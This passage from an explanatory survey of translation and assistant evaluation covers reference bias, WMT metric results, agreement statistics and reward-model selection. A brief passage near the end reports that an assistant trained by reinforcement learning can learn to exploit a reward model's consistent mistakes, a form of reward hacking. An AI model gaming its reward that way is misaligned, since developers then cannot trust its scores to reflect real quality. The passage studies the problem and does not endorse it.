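The bias also affects YiSi-1, a more sophisticated metric that compares the meanings of words and so can score "pills" as close to "tablets". It improved from 0.78 to 0.84 with the paraphrase. Of the six metrics tested, only TER, which counts the edits needed to turn an output into the reference, did not improve.

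### Do references sway human raters?

People should be better than BLEU at recognising when two differently worded sentences mean the same thing. WMT relied on this when it asked raters who didn't know the source language to compare translations with a reference. *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation* (Fomicheva and Specia, 2016) argued that raters still favour translations that resemble the reference.

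In one study, researchers took 100 machine translations from Chinese into English, each with four professional reference translations. They chose machine translations whose wording was much closer to some of the references than to others. Twenty English speakers, in four groups of five, rated from 1 to 5 how much of the reference's meaning each translation expressed. Each group saw a different set of references. Five more raters, who knew Chinese, compared the translations with the source text instead.

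Groups of raters scored the machine translation "But all this is beyond the control of you" against different references. Its average score was 3.4 with the reference "But all this is beyond your control", 2.8 with "But you can't choose that", and 2.0 with "However, not everything is up to you to decide." The last score is less clear evidence of bias, because "not everything" is a weaker claim than "all this" and the raters had to judge the translation against the reference's meaning.

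Fomicheva and Specia reported that pairs of raters who saw the same reference translation agreed slightly more than pairs who saw different ones, with a kappa of 0.197 against 0.163, a statistically significant difference. Average scores also differed between groups of raters given different references.

| Reference set | Average human score (1–5) | BLEU (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 0.165 |
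| 2 | 2.34 | 0.137 |
| 3 | 2.56 | 0.168 |
| 4 | 2.74 | 0.106 |

A year later, Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the data in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* and found several errors in how the original code calculated confidence intervals. After they corrected these, the intervals for the two kappas overlapped. They also pointed out that the average scores of raters who saw the same reference differed by up to 0.97 points, more than the 0.76 points between the highest and lowest groups.

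The correction to the intervals is convincing, but the comparison of averages isn't quite fair, because a group's figure is an average over five people and should vary less than half as much as one person's. Given how much the raters within each group differed, the four group averages should span only about 0.3 points if the references made no difference. The references probably did affect the scores.

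But the group with the fourth set gave the highest scores, although that set had the least overlap with the machine translations as measured by BLEU, so raters don't seem to have simply counted shared words. Perhaps those references were vaguer, or some of the others contained details that the machine translations lacked.

Ma and colleagues then ran a better test, in which professional translators corrected each machine translation using the source, without seeing any reference. A corrected version should differ from the machine's only where the machine was wrong. Crowd workers rated each machine translation twice, once against its corrected version and once against an ordinary reference. If unfamiliar wording put raters off, good but free translations should have scored high against the corrected version and low against the ordinary reference.

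That almost never happened. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.885 for the Chinese–English translations and 0.854 for 70 English–Spanish ones. BLEU scores against the ordinary references correlated with the corrected-version ratings at only 0.399 and 0.588. The 170 translations included two clear exceptions. In one, the reference contained a mistake. In the other, a system translated "a straightforward man" as *un hombre sencillo* (a simple man), while the reference said *un hombre sincero* (a sincere man). Both are possible, but a rater who can't see the English has to treat one as an error.

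The largest of these studies, *Machine Translation Human Evaluation* (Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues, 2018), did find some bias. It used 603 sentences from TED talks, translated by nine systems from Dutch into German and from Romanian into Italian. Linguists scored every translation against the source and again against a reference. Professional translators had separately corrected all nine systems' output.

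For Dutch–German, the source-based scores correlated at −0.547 with the amount of correction a translation needed, and the reference-based scores at −0.449. (The correlations are negative because better translations need fewer corrections.) The source-based raters may have had an advantage, since the translators who made the corrections also worked from the source.

Stronger evidence of this bias comes from another comparison by Bentivogli and colleagues, who measured how many edits would turn each translation into the independent reference. This measure reflects wording rather than quality. It correlated at −0.358 with scores from raters who saw that reference, but only at −0.192 with scores from raters who saw the source. Seeing the reference apparently made raters give more weight to matching it, though errors in the references could explain some of the difference.

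So references seem to bias raters, but much less than they bias BLEU scores. None of the three studies tested whether this bias changes which system ranks first. Showing raters the source instead of a reference avoids the problem, but then the raters have to be bilingual.

### References at WMT in 2025 and 2026

References still gave metrics an advantage on individual segments in 2025, even though language models could by then judge translations without them. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, the top three metrics on individual segments were all old ones. Metrics were scored by how often they agreed with a human rater about which of two translations of the same text was better, or that they were equally good. YiSi-1 scored 0.558 and chrF, which only compares sequences of characters, scored 0.554. GPT-4.1, the best of the twelve general-purpose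 language models that the organisers tested as judges, scored 0.489.

The organisers hadn't shown those twelve models the references, so comparing them with the old metrics was unfair. TASER, a metric built on OpenAI's o3, provides a better comparison because its developers submitted versions with and without a reference. It scored 0.549 with one and 0.499 without, so the reference closed most of the gap to YiSi-1. MetricX, a trained metric, gained less, rising from 0.524 to 0.539. Giving a model judge a good reference therefore seems worthwhile, even if the model could translate the text itself.

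Metrics that compare translations with a reference agreed less well with people when the reference was worse. WMT's human raters ranked the reference translation alone at the top in five language pairs, but around the middle in three others (English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German). BLEU, chrF, YiSi-1 and two similar metrics had correlations with human judgments of which system was better that were 0.14 to 0.16 lower in those three pairs than in the other five.

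Several reference-free judges improved by 0.11 to 0.20 in the same three language pairs. These judges don't use references, so worse references can't explain the improvement. The pairs must have been easier for them for some other reason, such as more training data in those languages. That makes the decline of the reference-based metrics look worse, since those metrics could have improved for the same reason. Still, a cleaner test would swap good and bad references within one language pair.

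In 2026, WMT changed how it produces references. For its metrics task, it planned to supply them for only some language pairs, using machine translations that people had corrected or that programs had selected and reviewed (WMT, 2026). Automatically selected references are called pseudo-references.

Such a reference most obviously favours the system that produced it. If a program selects the mistranslation "The doctor advised her to take the tablets with alcohol" and nobody corrects it, the system that wrote it gets a perfect BLEU score and every correct translation is marked down. A system tuned to score well on the selecting metric will also have its output selected more often than it deserves. Other metrics that use the reference then repeat the selecting metric's mistake, even if they would have judged the translation correctly without the reference.

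People who correct a machine translation remove errors but keep much of the machine's wording. In the Dutch–German data from Bentivogli and colleagues, systems needed edits amounting to 66% of the text to match an independent human translation, but only 30% to match the corrected version of their own output. Corrected translations were closer to machine output in general, with no clear advantage for similar systems from the same laboratory as the one whose output was corrected. Across ten references per sentence, the independent human translation was never the closest to the machine output.

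So metrics that use corrected machine output as references may underrate people who translate from scratch. This method moves references towards machine-like wording, the opposite of what paraphrasing does. But the nine systems date from 2017, and current language models may resemble each other less.

WMT's human rankings don't have this bias, because raters judge the translation against the source. The organisers label each reference as human, corrected or automatic, so researchers can look for the bias in the metrics. But each language pair has only one type of reference, so it will be hard to separate the effect of the reference type from the effect of the language.

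### Model answers, keys and criteria

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether she can freeze cooked rice. An evaluator could write a reference answer in advance, such as "Yes. Cool it quickly, freeze it in portions, and reheat it until it's steaming hot." A metric that compares wording would undervalue a correct answer that puts the reheating advice first or explains why rice can make people ill. The reference answer also sets a length and a choice of topics, which here are just the evaluator's preferences.

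A key of facts avoids most of this. It might list only "yes; cool quickly; reheat thoroughly", and a judge checks whether the answer contains those points in any wording or order. A key works best for questions with a settled answer. If the key is wrong or out of date, though, the judge will mark correct answers as errors. The key also doesn't cover any other claims the assistant makes. An answer could include all three points, claim that cooked rice keeps for a week on the counter, and still get full marks.

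A rubric, or list of criteria, can penalise such additions, but only those its writer thought of. Unless other criteria penalise padding, criteria that reward an answer for mentioning something also favour long answers, which have more chances to mention it.

A model judge can use any of these aids, but it needs to recognize when they are unreliable. If it always follows the reference answer, it will reject correct answers when the reference is wrong, but a correct reference won't help a judge that always trusts its own knowledge. Developers could measure this by planting some false references among the true ones and counting how often the judge's verdict changes. Translation researchers have checked human raters similarly by planting false error marks.

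### BLEU with references from strong models

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEUBERI* that BLEU works surprisingly well for judging assistants' answers, even though two good answers may share hardly any wording. They took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with two answers and a user's vote, and had strong language models write reference answers. They then used BLEU to pick the answer closer to the references.

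| Way of choosing the better answer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Larger reward model (27 billion parameters) | 77.6% |
| Smaller reward model (8 billion parameters) | 76.7% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Always the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from a very weak model | 60.9% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model, which would make the gap to BLEU even smaller. BLEU reached more than 72% with a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o.

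Chang and colleagues attribute the result to BLEU rewarding correct facts and proper formatting. In one of their examples, a user asked for the world's population in 2000, in both Ukrainian and English. The answer with the right figure, 6.1 billion, and a heading for each language scored 0.18, while the one that gave 6.955 billion in English scored 0.10. But BLEU doesn't weight matches by importance. Changing only the figure in the better answer would remove just the few matching word sequences that contain it.

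Shared style could explain much of the agreement. Developers train strong assistants on human preferences, so the assistants' answers tend to have the length, headings and phrasing that people like. An answer that resembles them will have those features whether or not it is right. Always choosing the longer answer, a rule that ignores content, got 65.1%, only nine points below BLEU.

Two other findings fit this explanation. First, BLEU agreed less with users when the references were much longer or shorter than the answers. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were about 4.5 times as long as the answers, brought agreement down to 69.5%, even though Gemini is a strong model. Second, BLEU matched the reward models best on writing and code, and poorly on mathematics and reasoning. Mathematics usually has a definite right answer, so a measure of correctness should do well there. Chang and colleagues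 suggest that BLEU fails because equivalent mathematical expressions can look different, which is plausible but also shows how much BLEU depends on form.

Their training experiments, which used BLEU instead of a reward model as the reward in reinforcement learning, support the more favourable view. A small Qwen model's average score over four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6 with BLEU and to 45.9 with a reward model. Human evaluators rated the two kinds of trained model about equally good, and the BLEU-trained models' answers were more factually grounded. A model that had learned only to imitate headings probably wouldn't have achieved these results. Still, copying a good teacher's sentences teaches some of the teacher's facts along with the style, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of learning facts and learning style.

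Paraphrased references could separate the effect of style from that of factual content. Linguists could write two new versions of each reference, one with the same facts in a different style and one in the same style with a wrong fact. If BLEU's agreement with users fell mainly with the restyled references, BLEU was mostly measuring style. For now, BLEU seems more useful as a supplement than as a replacement. Combining it with a reward model gave better agreement than either alone, which suggests that they measure partly different things.

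### Translated prompts

Translationese can affect the comparison of two assistants even if nobody uses a reference. Many multilingual benchmarks consist of machine-translated English prompts. To see whether this matters, Kreutzer and colleagues took 250 prompts that people had written in Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese or Turkish. They machine-translated the prompts into another language and back, had two small models answer both the original and translated versions, and used GPT-4o to compare the models' answers.

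Aya Expanse 8B led Gemma2 9B by 18 percentage points on the original prompts. Kreutzer and colleagues report that, with the same two models, Aya's average lead was 32 points on translated prompts. They suggest that Aya handled odd phrasing better because it had been trained on more translated text.

However, the effect depended heavily on the translator. The paper lists the change for each translator, along with an automatic score for translation quality.

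| Translator | Translation quality | Change in Aya's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 93.65 | 0.02 |
| Command A | 92.80 | 0.05 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 90.57 | 0.14 |
| NLLB | 90.03 | 0.06 |

Only Aya Expanse 32B, a larger model from the same family as the winner, changed the lead by as much as the headline figure. Poor translation alone can't explain this, because NLLB's translations scored slightly lower and changed the lead by less than half as much. The smaller Aya model may interpret the larger one's phrasing more accurately. That is only a guess based on one pair of models and four translators, but it is a good reason not to translate a test with a model related to one being tested.

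Kreutzer and colleagues recommend using prompts that people wrote in the language being tested or, failing that, checking and reporting the translations' quality. The advice applies to their own comparison of Aya with Qwen in 23 languages, which used prompts from Google Translate. Judging by the 0.02 in the table, translation probably explains little of Aya's 49-point average lead in that comparison, but translated prompts may affect Qwen differently from Gemma.

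## Measuring how well automatic scores agree with people

BLEU agreed with Chatbot Arena users on 74.2% of answer pairs, and its ranking of 22 translation systems had a Kendall's tau of 0.72 with the human ranking. These figures can't be compared, because the first is based on single answers and the second on averages over nearly 2,000 sentences. A metric that gets the averages right may still misjudge many of the sentences.

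Researchers measure separately whether a metric and human raters put the same system ahead on average (system-level agreement) and whether they agree on individual outputs (item-level agreement).

### Agreement on which system is better

To measure system-level agreement, researchers average each system's human scores and its metric scores, and then compare the two lists of averages. Pearson correlation measures how close the averages come to lying on a straight line. If h is a system's human average, m is its metric average, and a bar marks the mean over all systems, the formula is

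r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²)

A value of 1 means a perfect rising line, 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means a perfect falling line. Suppose five systems get these scores:

| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 83 |
| B | 81 | 82 |
| C | 82 | 81 |
| D | 83 | 80 |
| E | 40 | 40 |

The correlation across all the systems is 0.99, even though the metric ranks the four good systems in reverse order and the correlation among those four is −1. System E is so far below the others that it alone contributes 80% of the numerator in the correlation formula.

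Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn drew attention to this outlier problem in *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020). When a test includes one terrible system, it mostly measures whether the metric can recognise that system, which is easy to do without a metric. The gap between human and machine translations may likewise have produced much of BLEU's 0.99 correlation in 2002.

Pairwise accuracy avoids the problem by looking only at order. Five systems form ten pairs. The metric gets the four pairs that include E right and the other six wrong. With C for the number of pairs in the same order as the human scores and D for the number in the opposite order,

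pairwise accuracy = C / (C + D) = 4 / 10 = 0.4

Kendall's tau = (C − D) / (C + D) = −2 / 10 = −0.2

Without ties, tau is twice the accuracy minus 1, so the two carry the same information. Accuracy is easier to interpret because it is the chance that the metric ranks the better of two randomly chosen systems higher.

Both measures treat every pair alike. A and B differ by one point, which may be noise in the human ratings, but that pair counts as much as one with a 40-point gap. Thompson and colleagues proposed soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) in 2024 to deal with this. For each pair of systems, researchers calculate one p-value from the human scores and another from the metric scores. Here a p-value near 0 means that the first system is clearly better, one near 1 means that the second is, and one near 0.5 means that the scores can't separate them. Then

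SPA = the average over all pairs of 1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

The table shows how much credit a metric gets for one pair.

| Human p-value | Metric p-value | Pairwise accuracy | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 |

In the third row, the metric and the raters rank the two systems in opposite order, but neither set of scores shows a clear difference, so SPA deducts little. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) describes SPA as a heuristic, because a p-value doesn't measure the size of a difference. SPA is still useful for telling metrics apart. When the organisers of WMT's 2025 metrics task tried both measures, the metrics' scores barely changed, but SPA sorted the metrics into 20 statistically distinct groups, while pairwise accuracy produced only 10.

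A lead can be statistically significant on a metric and still be too small to predict what people will find, and none of these statistics shows how large it has to be before people would notice it. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* estimates this for each metric. A BLEU lead of 0.87 points has an 80% chance of being statistically significant on BLEU itself, but the lead has to be 3.0 points for an 80% chance that human raters also find a significant difference. For GPT-4.1 as a judge, which scores from 0 to 100, the corresponding leads are 1.5 and 6.1 points.

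### Agreement on single outputs

For single outputs, researchers also have to decide which outputs to compare. Suppose two assistants each answer an easy question and a hard one. People score the answers to the easy question 90 and 92, and the answers to the hard question 40 and 45. A metric based only on the question gives 80 to both answers to the easy question and 30 to both answers to the hard one. Its Pearson correlation with the human scores over all four answers is above 0.99, although it doesn't show which answer to either question is better.

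Perrella and colleagues (2024) therefore recommended grouping by item, so that only outputs for the same source text or prompt are compared. To catch tests that reward the wrong ability, they also built "sentinel" metrics, which deliberately lack information that any real judgment would need. If a sentinel does well on a test, the test is flawed. One sentinel works without the source text, and another uses only the source text.

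Ties cause more trouble at item level than at system level. Two systems' averages are almost never identical, but human raters often give two translations of one sentence the same score. Most metrics produce long decimals and almost never tie. If researchers count every human tie as an error for the metric, no such metric can do well. If they leave the ties out, they don't penalize a metric for giving different scores to equally good outputs.

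Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) proposed giving credit for correctly predicted ties:

accuracy with ties = (C + T) / all pairs

T is the number of pairs tied in both the human and the metric scores. To let a metric predict ties, researchers treat its scores as equal whenever they differ by less than some tolerance. They choose the tolerance that gives the metric its best accuracy. Suppose people score three answers 6, 6 and 4, and a metric scores them 81, 80 and 60. The metric gets two of the three pairs right with no tolerance, and all three with a tolerance of slightly more than one point.

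In WMT's 2025 results, ordering the translations at random without ties would score about 0.40 on this measure, not 0.5. The sentinel that is given only the source scored 0.193. It has to give every translation of a segment the same score, so it gets credit only for pairs that people scored as ties, which must have made up about 19% of all pairs. A random ordering would get those wrong and half of the rest right. YiSi-1's winning score of 0.558 is therefore better than it looks, though far from reliable.

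### A direct test on assistants' answers

WMT's Multilingual Instruction task applied these methods to assistants. In *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) had people rate 16 assistants' answers to the same 46 open-ended questions in 10 languages. One question asked for a news report on the opening of a shopping complex. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 7 for instruction following, naturalness and coherence. Thirteen language models then rated the same answers with the same rubric. The table shows six of these models.

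| Judge | Pairwise accuracy on assistants | Accuracy with ties on single answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Command A | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The best judges ordered 95% of the pairs of assistants the same way people did, but scored only about 0.57 on single answers. Mistral 7B was hardly better than chance at ordering assistants and still scored 0.45 on single answers, so the best judges scored perhaps 0.12 higher than a nearly useless one.

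The 95% is partly due to some assistants being easy to tell from the rest. People's average scores ran from 4.27 to 6.13, but the top ten of the 16 assistants were within 0.26 points of each other. A judge could get every pair with a weak assistant right and still be a poor guide to the leaders, which most users choose between. Several judges also rated their own answers. GPT-4.1 was one, but people put it first as well, so any preference for its own answers would have done little to lower its agreement with them.

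The judges agreed with people least on naturalness, at 0.55 or lower, compared with up to 0.59 for the other two criteria. Naturalness is also where people saw the largest differences between assistants.

The same paper tested model judges on summaries of customer reviews written in other languages. The best judges again agreed well with people about systems (0.91) and less well about single summaries (about 0.51). GPT-4.1 gave perfect marks to almost everything some models wrote. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the judges ranked the systems correctly by responding to properties of the text that the rubric doesn't cover. If so, the agreement could disappear with a different set of systems.

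On translation, GPT-4.1 scored highest, with 0.83 for systems, measured by SPA, and 0.49 for single segments. Translation researchers already knew that automatic scores agree well with people on averages and much less well on single items, and the same pattern appears with assistants. These numbers don't show that translations are harder to judge than assistants' answers, because the systems and the share of ties also differ.

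### How averaging hides mistakes

Suppose a judge compares two assistants' answers, there are no ties, and it picks the better answer on 57% of prompts. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it favours the better assistant on more than half of 100 prompts is

Σ C(100, k) × 0.57^k × 0.43^(100 − k), for k from 51 to 100

which is about 90%. Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 100. With 460 prompts, the chance is over 99%. A judge that is barely better than a coin on one answer can thus be excellent at choosing between assistants.

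The calculation shows only how such a large gap between the two levels can arise. Its 57% is not the same as the 0.57 from the Multilingual Instruction task, which gives credit for ties and has a different chance level.

Independence is the assumption that matters most. Suppose the judge gives long answers higher scores, and the worse of two assistants always writes longer ones. The judge might then pick the better answer on only 45% of prompts for this pair, even if it does well on most other pairs. Over 100 prompts, it would favour the better assistant about 13% of the time, and over 1,000 prompts, less than 0.1% of the time.

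Translation metrics can be biased between languages. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics on artificial translations whose quality the researchers controlled, and found that the metrics scored equally good translations differently depending on the language. As a result, scores averaged over languages disagreed with human judgment. More sentences per language would not have helped, because they would have shared the same bias. The paper proposes rescaling each language's scores so that equally good translations get equal scores.

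Averaging can also hide real improvements. When Kim and colleagues added a consistency pass to FACET, their automatic rater, the pass changed the scores of 2,726 of 26,885 items (10.1%) but did not change the ranking of the systems. A developer who looked only at the ranking would conclude that the pass did nothing, though someone translating a manual with inconsistent part names might find it the most useful part of the program.

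Real users' votes also show how weak item-level agreement can be. Kreutzer and colleagues took 200 Chatbot Arena comparisons in each of 18 languages and had four language models judge them. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Average alpha ranged from 0.20 for Aya Expanse 32B to 0.28 for GPT-4o. The best judge varied by language, with GPT-4o and Command A each leading in six, GPT-4-Turbo in five and Aya in one.

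An alpha of 0.28 is low, but people may not agree with each other much more than that. Agreement among professional translators who compared closely matched translations was 0.22 to 0.36. Nobody knows how well two arena users would agree on the same pair. Some disagreement with users is unavoidable, though, because no judge could predict careless votes or unusual preferences from the text.

### What WMT found in 2025 and 2026

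In 2025, language models led WMT's metrics task at system level but not at segment level. In 2026 they led at both. Tencent's description of its new translation model, *Hy-MT3* (2026), reproduces the scores from the official 2026 findings. The table shows some of these scores beside those from the previous year.

| Method | Systems, 2025 | Segments, 2025 | Systems, 2026 | Segments, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
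| Leading language model | 0.849 (GPT-4.1) | 0.489 | 0.924 (Gemini 3.6 Flash) | 0.736 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| COMETKiwi22 | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

The test must have changed between 2025 and 2026, because chrF is a fixed formula and its system-level score still rose by 0.10, more than the leading model's did. The higher scores are therefore weak evidence that model judges improved. The 2025 figures average over 14 language pairs and the 2026 figures over eight, and WMT also switched to contrastive ESA. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, a paper on their entry to the task, point out that nobody could know beforehand how scores from the new protocol would differ from those of earlier years.

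WMT also replaced its segment-level measure, and the 2026 figures use pairwise difference Pearson (PDP). For each pair of translations of the same source, researchers take the difference between the human scores and the difference between the metric scores, then calculate the Pearson correlation between these differences. Large differences count most, so misordering two translations that people scored 84 and 85 lowers a metric's result only slightly. Ties need no special treatment because a tie is a difference of zero. The drawback, as with Pearson correlation in general, is that a few disastrous translations can dominate the result.

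The 2025 results gave good reasons for a change. The sentinel that has no access to the source scored 0.494 on segments, slightly above GPT-4.1, which had access to it. At system level, the sentinel scored 0.572 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.849. The segment-level measure probably put GPT-4.1 at a disadvantage, since access to the source is unlikely to have made it a worse judge of single translations. Perrella and colleagues had found that accuracy with ties favours metrics with continuous scores, whereas language models tend to give round numbers. WMT's old metrics may never have been as far ahead on segments as they seemed.

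A more practical item-level test is whether a metric can find useless translations. In 2025, some systems translated into the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Serbian in Latin letters where the task required Cyrillic. The organisers counted a translation as catastrophic if a human rater gave it less than 10 out of 100, and checked how well metrics and a second rater could identify these cases. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the bad cases and raises few false alarms. For Serbian, the second rater got 86% and the best automatic judge 74%. For Egyptian Arabic, the figures were 98% and 84%, but the automatic judges added rather little there, because so many translations were catastrophic that a sentinel with no information about the translations got 76%.

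### Do metrics now match human raters?

In 2021, metrics agreed with professional error marking better than crowd ratings did. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested whether metrics also do as well as qualified raters. They treated one set of professional MQM ratings as correct, and scored other human raters and the metrics by their agreement with it. The same person never contributed to both sides of a comparison. The table gives the highest human and metric scores from four of their seven tests, using SPA for systems and accuracy with ties for segments.

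| Test | Human, systems | Metric, systems | Human, segments | Metric, segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2020 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| English–German, 2022 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| English–German, 2023 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| English–Spanish, 2024 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

Human raters clearly outperformed metrics in 2020, but by 2023 metrics did as well or better. Proietti and colleagues still think it is too early to claim parity. The 2023 English–German test had only 145 segments, and some of its human ratings looked poor. In the 2024 test, the human raters used ESA but were compared against a standard based on MQM, which put them at a disadvantage. In one test, a metric that judges only fluency did as well as the human raters at ranking systems, which suggests that the translations hardly differed in accuracy. A metric that misses reversed meanings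 would easily do well on such a test.

Noise in the human ratings makes it easier than it sounds for a metric to match a human rater. Suppose two raters' scores correlate at 0.5 because each rater adds random errors of the same size to the true quality. A perfect metric, which always gave the true quality, would correlate with either rater at only √0.5, or about 0.71, because it can't predict random errors. A metric that correlated with the first rater at 0.6 would agree with that rater better than the second rater does, yet still be well short of perfect. It would also agree less well than the average of four raters, which would correlate with a fifth at 0.63.

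A metric that beats one rater isn't necessarily better than people collectively. Developers train many metrics on ratings from large numbers of people, which averages out much of the noise that a single rater adds. This helps someone who can afford only one rating per item, but it doesn't imply a better understanding of the text.

The ceiling of 0.71 also assumes that the raters' errors are unrelated. If they all overlook the same kind of translation mistake, a metric that overlooks it too can score above the ceiling. Proietti and colleagues mention a 2024 metric that achieved exceptionally high agreement because its developers had fitted it to the same raters who supplied the standard. Near the ceiling, we can't tell from the benchmark whether a higher score reflects better judgment or closer imitation of the raters.

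A smaller comparison in *Hy-MT3* has similar problems. Ten professional annotators who had majored in English scored 651 translations between Chinese and English, and so did TransRubric, Tencent's own model judge. The annotators' ten scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points, compared with 3.3 for ten runs of TransRubric. Tencent concludes that its judge is far more consistent than people, but it compared ten different people with one program run ten times. A program that made the same mistake every time would also look perfectly consistent.

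The accuracy result is more informative. TransRubric agreed with the expert standard on 59.9% of pairs, a higher rate than seven of the ten annotators achieved. The annotators averaged 54.7%. The experts had built the standard by revising the annotators' scores, so if anything the standard favoured them. On this evidence, a team could reasonably replace a typical annotator with TransRubric, though it would still need the experts.

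Better raters would raise the ceiling on agreement, but they wouldn't settle which human ranking a metric should match, and a metric can't fully match two rankings that differ. Popov and colleagues collected annotations detailed enough to calculate several kinds of score, and found that different protocols and scoring methods ranked the systems inconsistently. They attribute this to combining several qualities into one number, which always favours some over others.

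### Combining metrics with a few human ratings

A team can combine a biased metric with ratings from expensive human raters. Gao and colleagues adapted a statistical method called prediction-powered inference to do this when comparing translation systems. People rate a small random sample, the metric scores everything, and comparing the two sets of scores on the sample shows how far off the metric is.

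Suppose assistants A and B each answer 1,100 prompts, and people rate both answers to 100 of them. On those 100, people put A ahead by 2 points on average, while the metric puts it ahead by 5. On the other 1,000, the metric puts A ahead by 6. The metric seems to exaggerate A's lead by 3 points, so the corrected estimate is 6 − 3 = 3. The general formula is

estimated lead = λ × (metric's lead on unrated prompts) + (human lead − λ × metric's lead on rated prompts)

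The weight λ sets how much the metric counts. With λ = 1, the estimate is 3, as above. With λ = 0.5, it is 0.5 × 6 + (2 − 0.5 × 5) = 2.5, and with λ = 0, it is the human figure of 2. For any fixed λ, the method gives the right answer on average, even if the metric is badly biased. Researchers can use the rated sample to calculate a λ that makes the estimate as precise as possible.

The number of human ratings this saves depends on r, the correlation between the human and metric score differences on single items. If there are many more unrated items than rated ones, the share of human ratings saved is about r². With r = 0.6, 64 ratings give the same precision as 100 would without the metric, while with r = 0.3 a team needs 91. So item-level agreement matters even to a developer who only wants to know which system is better, because a metric that gets the averages right but is erratic on single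 items saves few ratings.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024, using 20 to 200 human-rated inputs and 800 unrated ones. When they used only GEMBA, a model judge, the 95% confidence intervals were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Combining GEMBA with human ratings produced intervals that contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human ratings alone.

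They also recommend having people rate both systems on the same inputs. With human ratings alone, using different inputs for each system increased the variance by 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. In simulations with very small rated samples, the simplest significance test produced too many false positives, and a permutation test was safer.

The method removes the metric's bias relative to the raters, but not the raters' own bias. If the raters don't notice that "The concert is tomorrow" is wrong because the concert was cancelled, the corrected estimate will contain the same error. The method also corrects only averages, so the metric's score for any single answer is as unreliable as before. The experiments covered only translation, but the formula doesn't require a source text, so a team comparing assistants could already use it.

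Another approach uses the human ratings to build a better metric. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose criteria for a task, added suitable metrics from a collection of 48, and weighted them all by regression on fewer than 100 human ratings. On product descriptions, the combined metric reached a Kendall's tau of 0.38, compared with 0.27 for an ordinary model judge. On the helpfulness of chat answers, the difference was only 0.34 to 0.33, which is within the margin of error. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.34 means that the metric orders about two pairs in three correctly.

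The method can also fail. With the smaller of the two language models that Ryan and colleagues tried, its tau on travel plans was −0.03, compared with 0.20 for the ordinary judge. A team that fits a metric this way should set aside some human ratings to check it.

### What this means for reward models

A reward model scores single answers, so the result that judges order 95% of assistants correctly is weak evidence that a judge would make a good reward model. The item-level figures are more relevant. If a developer has an assistant write eight answers and shows the user only the one with the highest reward, the user doesn't benefit from the reward model being right on average.

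In reinforcement learning, each update draws on many scored answers, so the reward model's random mistakes partly cancel out, as they do in a benchmark. But the assistant can learn to exploit consistent mistakes, which don't cancel out, and the reward model's scores then agree less with people's as training goes on.

Developers usually choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark. A typical item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and the benchmark score is the share of items on which the reward model scores the better answer higher. This is pairwise accuracy grouped by item, so it avoids the outlier and grouping problems. But it measures agreement on a fixed set of answers, often written by other models, whereas in training the reward model must score whatever the new assistant writes.

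*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such scores predict results. The scores predicted results well when the reward model only picked the best of several finished answers. They predicted less well in reinforcement learning, where a reward model with a high score could still produce a poor assistant if the reward model and the assistant came from different base models.

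Razin, Wang and colleagues explained part of the gap in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on how far apart they are. If a bad, a good and an excellent answer get rewards of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the order is correct, but the assistant gains so little reward by improving that it learns very slowly. A reward model that scores the same answers 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8 gets one of the three pairs wrong, but the assistant quickly learns to avoid the bad answer. The paper proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can be a worse teacher than a less accurate one, and that the best reward model for one assistant may not be the best for another.

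Other experiments also suggest that moderate agreement can be enough. BLEU agreed with arena users less often than a reward model did, but people rated the assistants trained on the two about equally good. Ryan and colleagues report that one of their fitted metrics improved an AI system as much as a reward based on checkable success did. Both experiments are small, and neither shows that agreement is unimportant. They suggest that a developer who can afford it should train a small assistant with each candidate reward model and have people compare the results, instead of relying on a difference of a few points on a benchmark.

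## What happens when systems are trained on the score

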